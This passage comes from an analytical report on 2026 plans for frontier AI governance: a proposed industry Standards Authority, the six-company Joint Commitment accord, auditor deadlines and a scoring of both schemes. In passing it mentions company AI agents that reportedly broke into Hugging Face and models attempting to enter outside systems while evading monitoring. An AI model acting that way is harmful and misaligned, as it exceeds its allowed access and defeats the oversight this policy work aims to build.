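This change removes much of what Hassabis proposed. Only a government can require models to pass testing before they are sold in its market, so a private body cannot reach his second stage alone. A coordinated slowdown would also be legally riskier, since no agency would supervise the agreement and the companies already face a lawsuit over their public calls to slow down. Without the federal laboratories, the body might struggle to test for dangers when the testing requires classified knowledge.

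The founders could still give the Authority real power by signing contracts to obey its refusals, but they have announced no such promise, so only the voluntary first stage is left.

One argument for starting anyway is that a private body can begin writing tests within months, and Congress or a later administration could put it under supervision once it works. International accounting standards developed roughly this way, but it took decades and pressure from America's securities regulator.

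### What the companies have confirmed

OpenAI has confirmed that the three companies are working on a standards body. Hassabis's essay is also public, but it describes what he wants and is not the Authority's charter. Almost everything else known about the plan comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

According to these sources, the name is tentative and the founders hope to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan adds that the founders' working group has considered several well-known figures for chief executive, but this does not mean that any of them has agreed to serve. Later reports said the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. They did not describe any enforcement powers.

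The Authority was apparently still a plan in early December. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that the White House task force on AI decided that month to communicate with companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an older industry association. The task force would have had less reason to do so if the Authority had been operating.

Its coverage is also uncertain. Hassabis wanted to include every sufficiently capable model, but a private body can only cover companies that join. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Hadas Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta advised Trump against the idea. As long as the Authority only writes standards, Meta's absence would do the members little harm. If the Authority ordered them to delay a model, Meta could take their customers, and the members might leave, as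 companies A and B did in the release game.

It is also unclear how the Authority would work with CAISI, the government's testing centre. Cailian Press (2026), a Chinese financial news agency, reported in September that the companies had not settled how the body would divide the work with government. The Authority could write tests for CAISI to run, or each could run its own tests and reach a different result. Incident reporting could overlap too. California already requires large developers to report incidents, and the White House task force told companies in October to report them as well, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. If the Authority sets a third format, a company may spend the first days after an incident completing separate reports.

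### Five problems for an industry-funded body

Vinh Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Elham Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the government's standards institute. With Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, they examined the FINRA-style plans in July, when the body was still supposed to have federal supervision. They thought that such a body could be a reasonable answer to a real coordination problem, provided that its designers solved five others:

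1. *Independence.* Companies that pay for their own evaluators recreate the conflict of interest that discredited the credit rating agencies. FINRA gives its public governors a majority, but even these members may acquire new interests over time and move the board away from public priorities.
2. *National security.* A body that tests frontier models will discover things that are themselves state secrets, and its early access to every developer's models will attract spies. If intelligence agencies take it over, it will stop serving the public. If they have too little to do with it, it may leave dangerous abilities unexamined and an adversary may discover them first.
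3. *Legitimacy.* American allies will hesitate to let a body funded by American companies set international standards. The public will not trust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.
4. *Access and talent.* Developers now decide on access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements, and they employ a growing share of the people who can test frontier models properly.
5. *Measurement.* Models outgrow benchmarks, test results carry uncertainty that nobody reports, and a certificate issued on one day may not describe the same system a month later.

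The September plan makes the first and third problems harder to solve. A federal agency approves FINRA's rules, but nobody would oversee the Authority. Foreign governments are also asking for a different approach. On 22 September, two days before the plan for a private American body was reported, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI.

The second problem might be easier to solve if the Authority only certified auditors and never held the models itself. A spy who broke into one auditor would then get one or two companies' secrets instead of every company's. But there would be more places to break into, and a small auditing firm may have weaker security than a central laboratory.

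### Separating standards, infrastructure and evaluation

Nguyen and colleagues recommend dividing the work into three parts and funding each differently. Only neutral, non-industry money would fund the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Industry money would fund shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering organisation that could make different evaluators' results comparable. Public-interest institutions would then carry out the evaluations, possibly RAND, a research organisation with experience of classified work, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which specialises in civil rights.

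Under the reported plan, the developers' own body would write the standards, which is the role this proposal most firmly rules out for them. The plan is closer to the proposal on evaluation, since outside auditors would apparently do at least some of it. But the developers could also influence evaluation by certifying those auditors.

A total ban on industry money may be stricter than necessary, since international accounting standards are set without one. But a ban is easier to check, because outsiders can see whether a company has paid for a standard more easily than whether its payment affected the wording. Neutral institutions can also have past ties to developers, so a list of approved evaluators would need disclosure rules as well. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, for example, is a former trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

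Nguyen and colleagues would also tie funding to access in a single multi-year agreement, with access including models that a company uses internally but has not deployed. The agreement is perhaps their most useful suggestion for a private body, because it needs no new law. A developer that cut off access after a bad result would visibly break the agreement, and a well-drafted contract could oblige it to keep paying.

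To handle secrets, they suggest three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous abilities. A small group with security clearances could use government intelligence to improve the tests without letting the government write them. They also want stable careers for evaluators, with rules that discourage them from using the job as a route to one at a developer. Allied governments and public-interest groups would have seats too.

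On measurement, they advise certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than one model on one day. This avoids approving a version that changes the following week. But a good process does not prove a good result, as with the chemical industry's certificates, so a panel deciding on a release also needs evidence about the model itself.

### The accord of 29 September

While its plan for a supervised standards body stalled, the administration agreed a simpler scheme with the companies. On 29 September, Trump and executives of six companies signed the two-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company is called xAI, SpaceX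 or SpaceXAI in different reports. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list.

Meta signed the accord, although Zuckerberg had reportedly lobbied against the Authority two weeks earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* also lists Zuckerberg among the signatories, and the December reports on deadlines again include Meta. The two positions are consistent because the accord makes each company responsible for its own technology, whereas the Authority would let three of Meta's competitors write standards for the industry.

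The signatories made four commitments:

1. They will set up internal controls to monitor what their models can do, and whether the models are aligned, during both training and deployment. The controls must cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and keep models from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team will check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
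3. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors will receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

One advantage of these commitments over Hassabis's plan is that they apply from training onwards, while his review could begin as late as the last month before release. Several of the incidents that alarmed the public in 2026 happened during testing, before any customer could have been involved.

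The weakness is that none of the four commitments requires a company to hold back a model. Suppose an auditor discovers two weeks before a launch that the company's monitoring misses half of the model's attempts to enter outside systems. The auditor tells the board committee, which must make sure the company fixes the monitoring, but the company could still launch on schedule and fix it afterwards. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could stop the launch, but that power comes from the company's commitments to Delaware, not from the accord. At Meta, Zuckerberg could replace directors who tried to stop a launch.

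Internal checks can also have little effect. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored its employees' cybersecurity warnings months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Company emails showed that executives had called for faster testing. OpenAI already had a safety advisory group and a board committee, so the accord's second and fourth commitments would have changed little on paper.

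The White House announced no way of enforcing the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". He told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, although the third commitment requires an outsider to do something close to that. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but it sets no date or condition for doing so. This falls well short of the roadmap to mandatory rules that Yoshua Bengio had asked for.

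### Auditors before standards

The accord had no dates for two months. On 3 December, the White House task force and the six companies agreed on some, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Andrew Ferguson, who had urged suspicion of the companies' request for an antitrust exemption, attended as one of its vice-chairs.

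By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's report that the meeting "adds heft" to the still nonbinding agreement.

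The order of these steps is odd, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it has to have the standards that the auditor will presumably check. The auditor could help write the standards, which might improve them, but it would then be judging its own advice. There is also no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first board meeting could review compliance without an auditor's report. Faisal notes that the companies have no fixed date for fully implementing the safeguards, and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" they must monitor.

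Dealing with the government through the Frontier Model Forum creates a smaller problem. SpaceX and Nvidia are not members, so they would have to rely on an association that their competitors run. Amazon and Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, would help run the channel for it.

A company could meet every deadline by giving a lenient auditor a narrow task. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she would benefit from a rule that favoured accredited firms, but the question is a good one. If the Authority certified auditors, it could keep out incompetent ones, but its founders would also gain a say in who could audit them. In Gujarat, certification did not keep auditors honest while the plants they audited chose and paid them.

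### Opinions of the accord

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Juan Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the accord a positive step in many ways and a path towards a standard for self-regulation. However, Londoño finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center rejected the approach altogether. Duball quotes him as saying that the only way to reduce the harms of AI is through strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. "Only" is too strong, since OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without a legal order. But OpenAI did so by choice, and the accord would not have required it to.

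The six companies will probably form their teams, hire their firms and hold their meetings more or less on time, for the most part, because AI companies have mostly kept similar promises. Meeting these deadlines therefore won't settle this argument. It would be more informative to see what a company does when its new auditor reports, just before a launch, that the controls don't work.

### Scoring the two schemes

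The table applies the tests from the earlier sections. A rating of "Strong" would mean a scheme had arrangements like those that have worked elsewhere, such as binding decisions or auditors the audited company cannot choose. Unknowns do not count as failures.

| | Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Power over releases | Unknown; none announced | None in the four commitments |
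| Appointment | Unknown; the founders' working group has reportedly considered candidates for chief executive | Weak; each company hires its own auditor, and the committee consists of its own directors |
| Independence | Weak on oversight, since no government body would supervise it; funding unknown | Weak; the auditor depends on the company for the contract, with no announced protection |
| Review | Partial, if the reports are right; common standards for tests before release, but no word on who would run them | Partial; an outside check on controls from training onwards, but no verdict on each model |
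| Enforcement | Unknown | Weak; deadlines but no penalties |

Neither scheme earns a "strong". The accord's scores are fairly firm because its text is public. The Authority's are less certain because they depend on its charter, which could improve most of them or leave the Authority scoring below the accord.

The accord's score for enforcement could rise without federal action. If a company wrote the four commitments into its published safety framework, California's law would give them some legal force. A company that wanted to avoid that legal risk would leave them out, so whether the six companies include them will be a useful sign of how seriously they take the accord.

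### Facts that would change the scores

The most important missing document is the agreement that the Authority's members will sign. If it requires them to obey a refusal and to give a year's notice before leaving, the Authority will be a binding panel, with the antitrust risks that creates. If members only promise to consider its findings, then however good its tests are, it will be an advisory body.

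Who matches auditors with companies matters almost as much. If one of four certified auditors is lenient, a company that chooses its own auditor can pick the lenient one every year. If the Authority drew lots each year, the company would have a one in four chance of getting that auditor in any given year and a one in 64 chance of getting it three years in a row. If the Authority also paid auditors a flat fee from a common pool, it would have copied two of the main parts of the Gujarat reform, and the independence of both schemes would improve. The Authority could do this with its members' consent and would need no new power from Congress.

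Several other facts would move the scores by less:

- *The board.* A majority of members whom the founders neither appoint nor remove would raise the score for appointment. A board of company executives, like the Forum's, would lower the score for independence.
- *Who pays for the standards.* Foundation or government money would meet the main demand of Nguyen and colleagues, even if the developers paid for everything else.
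- *Membership.* It would help if Meta, SpaceX and a major developer of open-weight models joined. The Authority would also need to say whether it covers models that companies use only internally.
- *Relations with the government.* If CAISI cannot share classified findings with the Authority, a model could pass the Authority's tests and then be taken offline by the government, as Fable 5 was in June.
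- *Publication.* The accord sends auditors' reports to the board committee. If companies also published summaries, with the auditor's name and the scope of the work, outsiders could tell a thorough audit from a token one.

Some of these facts may emerge soon. The accord's last deadline is at the end of January, and the founders hoped to open the Authority around then. The White House task force began work in mid-October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027.
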